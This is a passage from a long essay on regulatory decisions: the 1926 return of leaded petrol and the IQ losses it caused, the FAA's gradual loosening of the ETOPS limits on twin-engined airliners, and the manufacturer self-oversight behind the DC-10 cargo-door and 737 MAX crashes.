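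This was close to loosening the rules with conditions attached, but the committee could only recommend further measurement, and the return to sale did not depend on the results. The Public Health Service drafted model rules for the states. Factories were to test new workers' blood weekly for the first month and take anyone with rising stippling off the job. The rules for garages and filling stations mainly covered carbon monoxide.

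By September 1926 Standard Oil stations were advertising the return of leaded petrol. In *Ethyl Gas*, an article in the communist *Daily Worker*, Sparks (1926) complained that the investigation had made everything all right for everyone except the people who made, mixed and handled the fuel. The local bans must have ended soon after, since within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

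### Who did the research afterwards

In 1926 the Public Health Service told the states that further research was under way. Kovarik finds that nobody acted on the committee's recommendation or on one member's advice to keep looking for less poisonous additives, and that independent research stalled for about forty years.

The industry paid for research instead, as it had already begun to do. A list of papers filed with the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925) includes a study of the hazards of distributing the fuel, presented to Ethyl's directors in November 1925. Robert Kehoe, who co-wrote the study, became the leading authority on lead for the next four decades. He was Ethyl's medical director while also teaching physiology at the University of Cincinnati and running a laboratory named after Kettering.

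Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural, that the body got rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold. He looked for the threshold by having volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. His work set the danger level at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors could see symptoms at these levels, so a child below 60 was counted as healthy.

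Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, say that scientists funded by the industry needed its approval to publish, and that most studies of leaded petrol before the early 1970s favoured the industry. Both were officials who drafted the later rule against leaded petrol, so they are hardly neutral, but Kovarik and the historians he cites describe the same arrangement. The U.S. Public Health Service did publish a report, *Public Health Aspects of Increasing Tetraethyl Lead Content in Motor Fuel* (1959), 33 years after the committee had asked for continuous study.

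The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who needed uncontaminated samples to work out the age of the earth. He found lead everywhere, including in his own hair, and in 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken modern contamination for a natural level. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) puts the pre-industrial level in blood at about 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. By the mid-1970s the average for American children under six was 16.5.

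### Why the harm stayed hidden

Lead causes latent harm, the delayed kind that short studies miss. Low doses usually cause no symptoms at first. Lead circulates in the blood for about 38 days, then the body stores it in bone and may release it decades later, for instance in pregnancy or old age. The committee had noticed that the body stores lead but had no way to track it.

The study also left out children, who were most at risk. They absorb four to five times as much environmental lead as adults, according to *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, and swallow more of it because they put dusty hands in their mouths. Their brains are still developing. The main damage is the loss of a few IQ points on average, which no doctor could detect in one child. Researchers can see it only by comparing many children with different amounts of lead in their bodies.

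Once nearly every car ran on leaded petrol, its effects became harder to measure because there were hardly any unexposed American children to serve as a control group. Bridbord and Hanson point out that scientists could not have identified the effects of blood lead levels below 10 micrograms until the phase-out had begun, because before then practically every child was above 10.

In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues published evidence that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse in class. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of lost IQ at fairly low exposure to that year. Later work lowered the level of concern further. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2005) pooled seven studies covering 1,333 children. It found IQ losses even in children whose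 blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 micrograms per decilitre, and no safe threshold.

### 824 million IQ points

The best-known estimate of the total damage comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used blood tests on 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, before such surveys existed, they predicted children's blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol Americans burned each year, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They sorted each year's children into seven bands of blood lead, gave each band an IQ loss based on the pooled analysis by Lanphear and colleagues, and multiplied by the number of people alive in 2015.

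By this method, more than 170 million Americans, over half the population, had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre in their blood as young children. That was the official level of concern in 2015, but when most of these people were small, doctors worried only about much higher levels. The estimated loss was 824 million IQ points in total, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

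McFarland and colleagues' figure covers all the lead in children's blood, including some from paint, pipes and food. It is often attributed to leaded petrol alone, as in Ritter's *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026). Petrol probably caused most of the loss, since McFarland and colleagues call it the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s, but they did not separate the sources. They also had to predict the blood lead levels of everyone born before 1976, assuming that petrol and blood lead moved together in the 1950s as they did in the 1980s.

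Other choices make the estimate understate the harm from the 1926 decision. It leaves out everyone born before 1940, everyone who had died by 2015 and everyone outside the United States. It covers only IQ, although lead also contributes to heart and kidney disease in adults. Blood tests may also miss part of a child's total exposure. The true loss could be much larger or smaller than 824 million IQ points, but it would still be large after any plausible correction.

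### The phase-out

The government started removing lead from petrol partly to protect catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases and are ruined by lead. Carmakers planned to use them to meet the limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on people. In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency added a separate rule on health grounds, to cut the lead in fuel for older cars as well. Even then the federal health department opposed the rule, and its secretary wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public.

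Ethyl sued. A panel of three judges set the rule aside, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. American petrol had averaged 2.2 grams of lead a gallon in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams by January 1986, and sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles ended in 1996. The industry had warned that up to 50 refineries might close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of one that did, a small old plant.

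Children's average blood lead fell almost in step with the lead in petrol, from 16.5 micrograms to 3.6 by 1996. The share of young children above 10 micrograms dropped by 98 percent between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Less lead in paint and food contributed, but blood lead also generally fell in other countries as they took lead out of petrol. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in a review of repeated blood surveys on six continents. In a few places, such as Christchurch in New Zealand, blood lead began to fall before petrol changed, so other sources must have mattered there. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021, but small piston-engined aircraft still use it.

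### Was there a case for the decision?

Lead benefited drivers because it was a very cheap way to raise octane, the measure of a fuel's resistance to knock. Higher octane allowed more efficient engines at a time when American geologists expected oil to run short. Keeping leaded petrol off the market would have meant finding an alternative or accepting weaker engines for a while.

The makers claimed that tetraethyl lead had no alternative, and Midgley told chemists so in April 1925. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argued that this was untrue, and documents in his later history support him. Adding 10 to 20 percent alcohol to petrol stopped knock as well as lead did, and about two dozen industrial countries used such blends. In September 1925 Howard wrote privately that petrol mixed with benzol, a coal product, equalled or beat Ethyl. Standard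 Oil was selling one such mixture around Baltimore and Washington.

It is less clear whether any of the alternatives to lead could have supplied the whole country at a similar price. They had to make up a large part of every gallon, while only a few grams of lead were needed, and benzol is mostly benzene, which causes cancer. Some historians of lead poisoning have accepted that the modern car depended on tetraethyl lead. But the conference never examined whether it did, because it decided at the last minute that alternatives were outside its remit. Refiners were already adopting better ways of making high-octane petrol, so without leaded petrol the most likely result would have been a few years of more expensive fuel or less powerful cars.

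In 1926, nobody could have predicted a loss of 5.9 IQ points. Instruments sensitive enough to trace small amounts of lead through the environment did not exist until the 1940s. But doctors had known for centuries that lead was a cumulative poison. Henderson had described slow, unnoticed harm before the committee met, and the committee listed most of the reasons its own study might be wrong.

Few other regulatory decisions have done as much harm as this relaxation. The committee's finding is easier to defend than the outcome suggests, because the committee had seven months and a small sample, saw no clear sign of injury, and asked for more work. There is also little evidence of capture, since public money paid for the study, although Kovarik thinks some members leaned towards the industry. The worse decision was to let the fuel spread across the country without the monitoring the committee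 had asked for, and to leave the research to the company that sold the additive. That comes much closer to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A modest programme of blood tests in the 1930s and 1940s, including children, might not have revealed the loss of IQ, but it could have shown lead building up in the general population decades before Patterson did.

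## Why did letting twin-engined airliners cross oceans turn out to be safe?

In 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to loosen its limit on how far twin-engined airliners could fly from an airport, but it kept counting engine shutdowns. Airlines could fly further only if the count stayed low. The committee that let leaded petrol back on sale in 1926 had also asked for continued measurement, but nobody did it.

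Under a rule dating from 1953, an airliner with fewer than four engines had to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at its speed with one engine stopped. Rules of this kind went back to 1936, when airlines had to show that there was a usable landing field at least every 100 miles along a route, according to the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985).

Regulators had good reason to be strict when airliners used piston engines. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that in 1952 a piston engine failed about once in every 4,000 hours. At that rate, a twin flying an hour from an airport would lose both engines, for unrelated reasons, about once in 8 million flight hours, or once every 16 years for a fleet of 200 aircraft each flying 2,500 hours a year. Larger piston engines also failed more often, so four small ones were safer than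 two big ones. Even with four engines, three Boeing Stratocruisers came down in the water after engine and propeller trouble, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Old Faithful*. The rule had little effect on airlines, since the twins of the 1950s could not fly far enough to cross an ocean.

Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines, and they did not become less reliable as they grew. In 1964 the FAA exempted three-engined jets from the rule but kept it for twins. By the late 1970s it was regulating twin-engined jets with a rule written for piston aircraft, much as Britain had regulated early cars with limits written for locomotives. Most other countries already had looser rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, recommended a limit of 90 minutes with all engines running, which is about as far as a twin flies in 120 minutes on one engine.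 Airlines had been flying the twin-engined Airbus A300 across the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean on that basis since 1976.

### Boeing's request and the FAA's refusal

Boeing wanted the change in order to sell the 767, a long-range twin that entered service in 1982. By DeSantis's figures, a flight from St Louis to Paris cost $56,000 in a 747 with 370 passengers and $30,000 in a 767 with 190. The cost per passenger was about the same, but a 767 could make money on a route with too few passengers to fill a 747.

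The FAA had already made small exceptions. In the Caribbean, where the weather was mild and there were many airports, it let Eastern Airlines fly A300s up to 75 minutes from an airport in 1977. It was less willing to let twin-engined airliners cross the Atlantic. In 1980 Boeing began pressing the FAA to allow it, and Lynn Helms, who soon took over the agency, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water.

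Helms doubted that, if one engine failed, the other could keep the aircraft flying and also power its other systems. He said this worried him more than engine reliability. An airliner's engines drive its generators and hydraulic pumps, and supply the hot air that keeps ice off the wings. An aircraft that loses one engine also has to fly lower, where ice is more likely to form. Boeing responded by adding equipment, including a fourth electrical generator and enough fire suppressant in the cargo hold for a long diversion. Helms had softened his position by the time he left in January 1984.

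Dick Taylor, the Boeing vice president who led the campaign, argued that a third or fourth engine protects passengers only when two engines fail for unrelated reasons. Some causes stop every engine at once. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel over Canada because of a mistake in converting units. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it without power at a former air base. A month later both engines of a United Airlines 767 overheated, and the crew had to shut them down. The plane fell about 4,900 feet before the crew restarted them.

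A representative of Britain's airline pilots objected that the change would amount to flying passengers across water on a single engine, which nobody allowed over land. McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin of its own to sell, called the change a "totally new risk" that the industry had little ability to offset.

### Permission in steps

The FAA issued its terms in June 1985 under a programme called ETOPS, for extended-range operations with two-engined aircraft. It did not have to change the 1953 rule, which already let the head of the agency approve exceptions. Each exception needed two approvals, one for a particular combination of aircraft and engine and one for the airline. The FAA looked for:

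- at least 250,000 hours of service by that engine on that aircraft, with about 0.05 shutdowns or fewer per 1,000 engine-hours, which is one in 20,000 hours;
- three or more independent sources of electrical power;
- enough fire suppressant in the cargo hold for the longest diversion, plus 15 minutes;
- twelve months' experience of flying that combination, on the airline's part;
- a maintenance programme able to keep the engines reliable.

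The maintenance conditions became detailed. FAA (2007) lists a special check before each departure, monitoring of engine condition and oil consumption, and procedures to keep a mechanic from making the same mistake on both engines.

Airlines got longer limits as the record improved:

| Year | Longest diversion on one engine | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
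| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 months' experience with the aircraft |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months' flying at 120 minutes |
| 1995 | 180 minutes on delivery (Boeing 777) | 0.02 | Testing in place of service experience |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 0.02 | Only when weather or airport conditions ruled out 180 |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 minutes, up to the aircraft's design limit | 0.01 | Satellite voice link and other equipment |

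The first flight, by Trans World Airlines from Boston to Paris in February 1985, used a 75-minute limit and carried eleven FAA representatives. Between May 1985 and December 1986, airlines made about 13,000 such flights and reported 25 incidents, in 21 of which the aircraft turned back or diverted. Six of the 25 happened more than an hour from an airport. One FAA official was "a little surprised" by how often engines had problems in the first six months. Poor maintenance had caused oil shortages in three cases, including one where mechanics had left a part loose on a gearbox.

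The move to 180 minutes was less careful. The FAA had commissioned a review from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft* (Simpson and Ausrotas, 1987), but resisted giving it to the pilots' union, which got it a year later. The review found that the FAA measured diversions in still air, so a headwind could make one 20 percent longer than the fire suppressant would last. It also found that airlines did not have to practise a long diversion on one engine, so passengers might be on board the first time a crew tried it. In January 1988 three 767s diverted within four days, two of them on extended flights. The FAA announced in February that it would speed up its decision, and in December it approved 180 minutes but cut the permitted engine shutdown rate by more than half.

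The FAA also tracks the engine shutdown rate of each airframe-engine combination across the world fleet over a rolling 12 months. If the rate rises above the target, the manufacturers must explain how they will reduce it, and the FAA can order repairs or withdraw approval for every aircraft of that type. The FAA does not revoke a single airline's approval for a high rate alone, because one shutdown can put a small fleet over the limit. Ten twins flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above a limit of 0.01. A fleet of 100 flying the same hours could have seven shutdowns and stay below it. The FAA instead looks for a common cause, and if it finds one in the airline's own programme, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw approval until the airline fixes the problem.

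A shutdown rate like this can be manipulated. Defense Daily pointed out that a crew could finish a flight with a troubled engine throttled back to idle, which might not count as a shutdown but would carry some risk of a worse failure.

### Approval on delivery for the Boeing 777

By 1990 Boeing was developing the 777, a much larger twin, and the existing rules would have kept it off most ocean routes for up to two years. Airlines did not want to buy a long-range aircraft that they could not use on long ocean routes. Boeing therefore asked the FAA to accept testing in place of in-service experience and to let the 777 fly up to 180 minutes from an airport from its first day in service.

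This was the boldest of the steps, because it was taken without the service record that had justified the earlier ones. The FAA agreed in 1994, on the condition that Boeing design out faults that had caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft, run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights, and report and fix every problem that turned up. Test crews flew eight diversions of 180 minutes on one engine, a total of 24 hours, which was as much as the 767 had accumulated in diversions during its first five years of extended flights. FAA officials spent 120,000 hours reviewing the aircraft themselves, about three times as many as on any other.

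One critic, a former FAA official, said that no amount of testing could replace day-to-day use. European regulators limited the 777 to routes within 120 minutes of an airport until each engine type had flown 20,000 or 50,000 hours. United Airlines, the first to fly it, kept to 120 minutes for a few months to satisfy its pilots. The 777 went on to have a good record, though two airlines had oil-loss incidents with it in December 1999, one of which affected both engines.

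### The odds of losing both engines

The 0.02 limit allows two shutdowns per 100,000 engine-hours. An eight-hour flight on two engines uses 16 engine-hours, so the chance of a shutdown is 16 × 0.00002, or about 3 in 10,000. If that happens three hours from an airport, the other engine has to run for three more hours. The chance that it also stops in that time, for an unrelated reason, is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives about one flight in 52 million. At the 1,000 extended flights a day that airlines flew by the early 2000s, that is one double shutdown about every 140 years.

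The same method can be applied to the other limits, always for an eight-hour flight:

| Aircraft and limit | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion | Chance of losing both engines for unrelated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston twin, 1950s rule | 0.25 | 1 hour | 1 in 1 million |
| Jet twin, 1985 limit | 0.05 | 2 hours | 1 in 12.5 million |
| Jet twin, 1988 limit | 0.02 | 3 hours | 1 in 52 million |
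| Jet twin, 2007 rule | 0.01 | 5.5 hours | 1 in 114 million |

Each time the FAA let twin-engined aircraft fly further from an airport, it also required more reliable engines, so the calculated risk fell. The calculation multiplies by the shutdown rate once for each engine, so halving that rate cuts the risk to a quarter, while doubling the diversion time only doubles the risk. The calculation also overstates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that every shutdown happens at the worst point of the route.

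The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) refined the method by multiplying the square of the shutdown rate by the length of the route and the average distance to an airport. It concluded that at about 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, unrelated engine failures were no longer a reason to limit how far twins could fly from an airport. The agency still wanted twins to stay within 180 minutes of an airport where they could, because longer diversions are riskier.

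The calculation depends on the two failures being unrelated. If just one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine, the chance per flight of losing both engines this way is 3.2 in 10,000 divided by 1,000, or about one in 3 million. That is about 17 times the risk from unrelated failures. Defense Daily made the same point but put the figure at 1,668 times, though its own assumption gives 17. Better engines reduce this risk less, because halving the shutdown rate only halves it.

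A single cause, such as bad fuel management, a repeated maintenance error or volcanic ash, can stop more than one engine. AVweb's *ETOPS Mania*, which opposed longer limits, cited ash as a reason to want more than two engines, but its example was a 747 that lost all four after flying into ash near Anchorage in 1989, though the crew restarted them. Pilot error can also turn damage to one engine into the loss of both. In 1989, after one engine of a British Midland 737 was damaged, the crew shut down the other by mistake, and the aircraft crashed just short of the airport when the damaged engine failed.

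### What happened on the flights

By 2007 twins had made more than 5.5 million extended flights, according to *The New FAA ETOPS Rule* (2007) by Ekstrand, Pandey and Spenser, who all worked for Boeing. DeSantis found that, up to 2013, no such flight had been lost to a danger that the programme was meant to address. He excludes four well-known accidents, mainly because pilots caused them or because they happened on landing. The exclusion is less clear-cut for one of them, a British Airways 777 that came down short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008. It was landing, but a single cause, ice in the fuel system, had cut power to both engines.

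The system worked in what was then the longest diversion on record. In March 2003 a bearing failed in one engine of a United Airlines 777 between Auckland and Los Angeles. The crew flew on the other engine for 177 minutes, against headwinds, and landed safely in Hawaii.

Air Transat Flight 236 came much closer to disaster. In August 2001 its Airbus A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic without the crew realising. Both engines stopped, the second about 75 miles short of an airfield in the Azores, where the crew glided to a landing. The FAA wrote that this aircraft and the Air Canada one of 1983 had been "extremely lucky". Five months before the Azores landing, a United 767 had briefly lost power in both engines while climbing out of Hawaii. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a shared cause, we would expect about two such events in 5.5 million flights, so two in one year is a reminder that the calculated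 odds never covered the whole risk. A record without losses doesn't prove extreme safety either, because it would still be just about consistent with a true risk of one loss in 2 million flights.

Engines became more reliable. Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best the industry could achieve, and by 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. Some of this would have happened anyway, since engine makers had been improving their products for decades. The best evidence that the programme helped comes from United. It used the same maintenance methods on its 747s, though no rule required it to, and had far fewer shutdowns. Airlines also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. At a 1991 seminar they put the average cost of one at $850,000, more than the yearly profit on a typical aircraft.

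By then the programme had shown that some of its conditions made sense for any aircraft. Only about a quarter of diversions were due to engines, and a fire or a sick passenger is just as urgent with four engines as with two. Many 747s carried only 90 minutes of fire suppressant. The 2007 rule therefore applied parts of the system to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport. It also required crews to plan for headwinds on the longest diversions, which addressed a criticism made in 1987, and required new designs to warn pilots of low fuel. On routes of up to 180 minutes, the FAA exempted existing twins from the fuel warning, including the type that had glided to the Azores.

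### Airbus's objections

Airbus supported longer limits when it had twins to sell, but opposed them when it had a four-engined aircraft competing with Boeing's twins. In 1983 it defended the 90-minute limit, which suited its A300. By the early 1990s it was selling the four-engined A340, which could cross the Pacific from the day an airline received it, and it opposed letting the 777 fly extended routes from delivery. DeSantis says it did so to protect A340 sales. In 1996 it joined Boeing in asking for a 15 percent extension to the 180-minute limit. Around 2000, when Boeing wanted 240 minutes, Airbus objected again, saying nobody had tested twins in a North Pacific winter.

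Airbus had a commercial motive for objecting, but the point about the North Pacific was reasonable. Airbus's worst fear, that one or two dramatic incidents would turn the public against extended flights, did not come true, even after such an incident on one of its own aircraft. Boeing had a commercial motive too. It was the main sponsor of the change and supplied much of the evidence for it, including the study showing that a four-engined airliner might not have enough fuel to reach an airport after losing cabin pressure.

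Loosening the rule turned out to be the right decision. Keeping the 60-minute limit would have meant longer routes, more fuel and fewer direct flights, all to protect against a failure that had become very rare. How much the FAA's conditions contributed is less clear, because several countries had let twins fly similar distances with far fewer requirements and no serious trouble. If the FAA had simply exempted twins, as it had exempted three-engined jets in 1964, they would probably still have been safe most of the time. But the agency would not have found the loose gearbox parts and oil shortages so quickly, and it would have had no ready way to restore the limits if the engines had turned out worse than expected. The method worked partly because engine shutdowns are common enough to count and usually harmless, so the FAA could learn from them without waiting for a crash.

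### The 787's batteries

Boeing designed its next airliner, the 787, for extended flights from the start. It entered service in 2011 with approval to fly up to 180 minutes from a suitable airport. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later a battery overheated in flight on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing in Japan. Regulators grounded all 50 then in service, the first time they had grounded an airliner model since 1979.

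The fires involved the 787's lithium-ion batteries, not its engines. The 787 was the first Boeing jet to use these batteries, which are lighter than older types but can overheat and feed their own fires. The FAA knew this and set special conditions for them in 2007, but it did not ask for anything like the service record or the thousands of simulated flights that it demanded of a new engine. All Nippon Airways had replaced ten of the batteries in the months before the fires, and five of those had shown an unexpectedly low charge. A similar pattern in an engine would have set off an investigation. DeSantis argues that regulators should apply the approach they use for engines to any new technology in an aircraft.

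Nobody had found the cause of the battery failures, so Boeing changed the battery and its charger and put the battery in a steel box with a vent to the outside. The 787 returned to service in April 2013.

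## What went wrong when aircraft makers were trusted to settle safety questions themselves?

The FAA kept its own count of engine shutdowns while it let twin-engined airliners fly further from land. It relied much more on the manufacturer's word about the cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1972, and about flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX four decades later. The same number of passengers and crew, 346, died in each case.

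### The DC-10's cargo door

The DC-10, a three-engined wide-body jet, entered service in August 1971. Its cargo doors opened outwards, so in flight the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, explained the lock in *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973). An electric motor drove hooks around rollers on the door frame, far enough that the pressure could not push them back. A ground worker then pulled down a handle, which slid locking pins behind the hooks and closed a small vent in the door. If the hooks stopped short, the pins could not slide in, so the handle was supposed to stick and the vent to stay open, which would prevent the aircraft from building up normal pressure.

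On 12 June 1972 a worker in Detroit had trouble with the cargo door handle on an American Airlines DC-10 and forced it shut with his knee. Investigators later found that about 120 pounds of force bent the mechanism enough to stow the handle with the locking pins out of place. The bending could also turn off the warning light in the cockpit, so the crew took off unaware of the problem. The door blew off at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above broke the floor, which carried the cables for the tail controls and the rear engine.

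The captain, Bryce McCormick, had worried about losing those controls. Months earlier he had spent hours in a simulator learning to steer a DC-10 with its engines alone, as Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* recounts. He landed in Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived.

There had been warnings before the Windsor accident. A cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and airlines had sent in more than a hundred reports of trouble closing the doors. Thirteen days before the accident, McDonnell Douglas recommended heavier wiring because some latch motors were getting too little power. American Airlines was not required to fit it and had not yet done so.

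### The order the FAA never sent

In July 1972 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a door lock whose handle would not stow unless the pins were in place. It also recommended vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing a door would not break the floor.

An FAA airworthiness directive legally requires a repair by a set deadline and reaches foreign airlines through their governments, while a manufacturer's service bulletin only recommends one. FAA staff wrote a directive on the door but never released it. Instead, John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, agreed by telephone with Jackson McGowan of McDonnell Douglas that the company would send out bulletins, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a 1976 television programme. Critics called this a "gentleman's agreement". Shaffer said in his defence that they knew what was wrong and how to fix it, and expected to have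 every aircraft fixed by that Friday evening.

McDonnell Douglas never explained why it opposed a directive. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* suggested that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. McDonnell Douglas was competing with Boeing and Lockheed when few people thought the market could support three wide-body jets.

The bulletins recommended less than the NTSB had wanted: a small window through which ground staff could see the pins, a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle, and clearer instructions. Several aircraft still lacked the changes eight months later. Shaffer wrote to the NTSB that complete venting of the floor might not be feasible.

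Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the General Dynamics division that built the DC-10's fuselage as a subcontractor, did not think such fixes were enough. In June 1972 he wrote a memo warning his managers that cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years, and that he "would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane." Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's managers decided not to pass on the warning because they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew.

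On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London, carrying many passengers because of a strike at British Airways. The hooks on the rear cargo door had stopped short again, but the worker who closed it noticed nothing odd because badly adjusted pins let the handle go down without unusual force and a badly adjusted switch turned off the warning light. The window for checking the pins was too small to see through easily, and nobody looked. The door came off at about 11,000 feet. The floor, more heavily loaded than the one at Windsor, collapsed and cut the control cables. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

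Within four days the FAA made the 1972 bulletins compulsory. Its order, *AD 74-08-04* (amended version, 1975), required airlines to fit the inspection windows and check the doors before the aircraft flew again.

### Would a binding order have prevented the Paris crash?

The FAA is unsure that a directive in 1972 would have prevented the crash, because the aircraft's records falsely showed that the work had been done. The Turkish DC-10 was still in the factory when the bulletins came out, and three inspectors signed to say that it had received the support plate. The plate had not been installed, and the manufacturer's division president told Congress that he could not explain why.

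That is a fair point, but it doesn't excuse the agreement. If the FAA had issued a directive, it would have supervised compliance, and someone from outside the company might have looked at the door. Floor vents would also probably have saved the aircraft after the door came off. In 1975 the FAA ordered stronger floors or better venting on every wide-body jet in service, including the DC-10, although Shaffer had earlier doubted that full venting was practical. A congressional committee accused the agency of "a sluggishness that approaches an indifference to public safety".

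Replacing the directive with a promise was a harmful relaxation. A directive would have caused McDonnell Douglas some embarrassment and taken airlines a few days of work. The company was to blame for the missing plate and the false records, but the FAA had decided not to require changes to the floor and to let the manufacturer vouch for its own repairs. The agency was also slow to review the doors of other airliners, waiting until 1989, after a Boeing 747 lost one near Hawaii and nine passengers were swept out.

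### How delegation grew

When the DC-10 was new, the FAA had for decades routinely appointed manufacturers' own engineers to check designs on its behalf. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that such designees performed more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities.

The FAA used to appoint each company engineer who acted on its behalf, and those engineers dealt with the agency directly. In 2005 it issued a rule creating Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that gave the authority to the company, which chose and supervised the staff. Manufacturers supported the change, and unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected. Boeing joined the programme in 2009. About 1,500 of its employees came to act for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office of 40 to 50 people.

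Congress went further in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which required the FAA to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved manual. The agency could limit a function only if an inspection or investigation showed that safety and the public interest made this necessary. The main trade groups for aircraft makers had pressed for fuller delegation, and the New York Times reported in October 2019 that Boeing had lobbied hard for the provision. Ali Bahrami managed the FAA office responsible for large airliners until 2013, when he went to work for the Aerospace Industries Association, one of those trade groups. In 2017 he returned to run the FAA's safety division.

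The law had support from both parties. The House passed it by 398 votes to 23, and Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the Democrats who later led the House's investigation of the 737 MAX, had co-sponsored the original House bill. The law came too late to affect the MAX's approval, because the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 and the president signed the law in October 2018, 24 days before the first crash. To the extent that delegation was to blame for the MAX, the fault lay in the 2005 programme and the way the FAA ran it.

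### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and based it on a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To address this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal part of the tail and push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS activated when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

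*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Much of the report concerns authorised representatives, the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew told the FAA |
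| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan; the committee found no evidence that he told the FAA |
| 2015–16 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and raised concerns about repeated activation | The representative did not pass on the 2016 concerns |
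| March 2016 | Managers approved a stronger MCAS at low speed, and within hours Boeing asked to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed to the deletion; the officials who approved it did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
| 2017–18 | Boeing delivered MAXs on which the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work | A representative who knew did not tell the FAA |

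The redesign let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from an original limit of 0.6. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta and counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. MCAS pushed the nose down four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

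Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's design, a replacement sensor that a Florida repair shop had set wrongly, and gaps in the airline's maintenance records. But the design allowed a single bad part to set off the chain of events that led to the crash.

### Weak rules and withheld information

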